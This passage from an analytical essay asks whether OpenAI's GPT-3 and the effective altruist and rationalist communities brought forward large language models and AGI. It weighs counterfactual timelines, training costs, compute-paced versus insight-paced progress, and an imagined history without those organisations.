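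Gopher comes closest to being an exception, because DeepMind had begun to scale up language models before GPT-3. If Cottier is right that GPT-3 sped DeepMind up by about six months, DeepMind would otherwise have trained a model like Gopher around the middle of 2021, about a year after OpenAI's announcement. His range of estimates allows for any time from January 2021 to the middle of 2022. If DeepMind had then been as slow to publish as it was with Gopher, outsiders would have learned in 2022, rather than 2020, that scaling worked.

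Falling prices roughly limit how long the delay could have been. Suppose no company would ever have spent more on an unproven language model than the $350,000 or so that NVIDIA's run would have cost at list price. GPT-3 would then have had to become about 30 times cheaper before anyone trained it. Between GPT-3 and Meta's replica two years later, the price of the final training run fell about sevenfold, halving every eight or nine months. At that pace, the price would have reached NVIDIA's level after three and a half years, in late 2023. Gwern cites a slower estimate, in which the cost of a given level of performance halves every 16 months. At that rate, it would have taken more than six and a half years.

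Google had already spent far more than that on Meena, so this upper limit on the delay is too high for Google. For the industry as a whole, the limit is an argument against a delay of more than a decade, but a delay of several years is still conceivable if nobody had been willing to spend millions on a guess.

### Whether compute or insight sets the pace

Suppose that OpenAI did bring large language models forward by some years. Whether it also brought AGI forward depends on what holds AGI back.

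In one simplified picture, AGI arrives when chips are cheap enough, whatever any one laboratory does. Moravec (1998) took a similar view in *Power and Presence*, writing that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". A laboratory that spends heavily in the meantime only makes the intermediate models arrive earlier. People can then study them sooner, and progress is smoother because there is no large stock of unused computing power that could produce a sudden jump.

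On the opposite view, computing is already cheap enough, and progress depends on a series of discoveries that each build on the last. The transformer was one such discovery, and so was the finding that scaling works. A laboratory that makes one discovery early therefore brings all the later ones forward.

To illustrate the difference with made-up dates, suppose that large language models arrived in 2020 instead of 2024 because of OpenAI, and that AGI would otherwise have come in 2040.

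| | Language models | AGI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without OpenAI | 2024 | 2040 | 16 |
| With OpenAI, if compute sets the pace | 2020 | 2040 | 20 |
| With OpenAI, if insight sets the pace | 2020 | 2036 | 16 |

People who want time to make AGI safe would welcome the second row. They would regret the third, unless they think, as some do, that nobody could do useful safety work before language models existed. On that view, only the years between language models and AGI count, and early scaling does not reduce them in the third row either.

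Neither picture is right as it stands. In particular, the compute picture wrongly assumes that the supply of computing grows on its own schedule. OpenAI's own analysis found that the largest training runs grew mainly because researchers learned to use more chips and were willing to pay for them. GPT-3 made companies more willing to buy chips, so it probably brought forward the computing that, in this picture, determines when such a model would be built.

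The insight picture also has a problem, because it is hard to say what counts as an insight. GPT-3 used a published method and a design OpenAI had already tried, but it showed that an old and expensive idea worked. People who count that as a discovery will think OpenAI made the whole sequence happen earlier. Others will disagree because they think a price cut would soon have led another company to the same knowledge.

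### The influence of effective altruists and rationalists

Some people hold effective altruists and rationalists responsible. The effective altruism movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of its members came to see AI as a grave danger. The rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, had similar worries earlier. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* accuses effective altruists of helping to build the AI they feared.

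The essay describes Amodei and Paul Christiano as early effective altruists who helped invent training on human feedback, the method that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. It also claims that a small group of effective altruists found the scaling laws early and so took the risk out of spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. It argues that nobody would have been willing to spend that much without the laws, and that it was not obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on language models. It concedes that all this might have happened anyway.

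Researchers did not have to be effective altruists to find that error falls predictably with data. Baidu's researchers found power laws for language models while trying to improve products, not to protect against AGI, and Bell Laboratories had used similar curves long before.

But Baidu also supports the accusation in a way, because it published the curves but did not build a large language model. OpenAI had its laws for only a few months before it announced GPT-3. This suggests people like Amodei mattered more for acting on the laws than for finding them, a difference the essay doesn't address. Baidu is also not a fully independent case, since Amodei had worked there, though he had left by the time of the 2017 study.

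The claim about appetite goes too far. NVIDIA and Google trained language models of more than 8 billion parameters before OpenAI published its scaling laws, and Microsoft did so within weeks of their publication. The laws themselves did not support spending hundreds of millions of dollars either. Cottier estimated that all the computing for GPT-3, including failed runs and trials, cost about $49 million, and the larger sums came after GPT-3 had shown that such spending produced results.

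Many of the central people would have worked on neural networks anyway. Hinton, LeCun and Sutskever had their own reasons for doing so. Those who think the movement made little difference add that the idea of thinking machines was already well known from the Turing test, a computer's victory over the world chess champion and decades of science fiction. They expect that without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, other founders would have met other investors and reached much the same point six months to a year later.

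### An imagined history without them

One writer has explored the question in a story in which nobody takes AGI seriously and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese laboratories still develop the transformer, because it helps with translation and runs well on their chips. In 2021 cloud companies quietly start selling a language model a little better than GPT-2 as one more piece of infrastructure. Nobody calls it intelligent, and customers use it for help desks and purchasing.

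In the imagined world, serious scaling starts around 2025. Models reach the size of GPT-4 about three years later than they really did, but better chips mean they cost only millions of dollars to train. By 2028 this world has mostly caught up with a forecast of fast progress in the real one. Its engineers treat each dangerous behaviour as an ordinary fault and respond with a patch or a new dashboard. By the time safety looks urgent, companies already depend on the systems.

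The writer admits that a story is not evidence and offers it as a warning against another story, in which a world without these people would have had more time to prepare. Its outcome depends heavily on its assumptions. The transformer arrives on schedule, and chip production expands faster than it really did because the Dutch company that makes the key machines licenses its technology to others. Cheap chips make a late start followed by a rapid catch-up almost guaranteed, so the story takes the availability of computing power for granted.

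Some readers objected that the changes would be much smaller, or that companies selling chatbot companions would have discovered the value of large models and the trouble they can cause. The writer replied that people too easily treat technology as predetermined, and gave the example of solar power, which companies largely neglected for a couple of decades after the 1970s. But solar power had to compete with cheaper electricity, whereas language models in 2019 were already improving with size, and three companies other than OpenAI were enlarging them for their own reasons.
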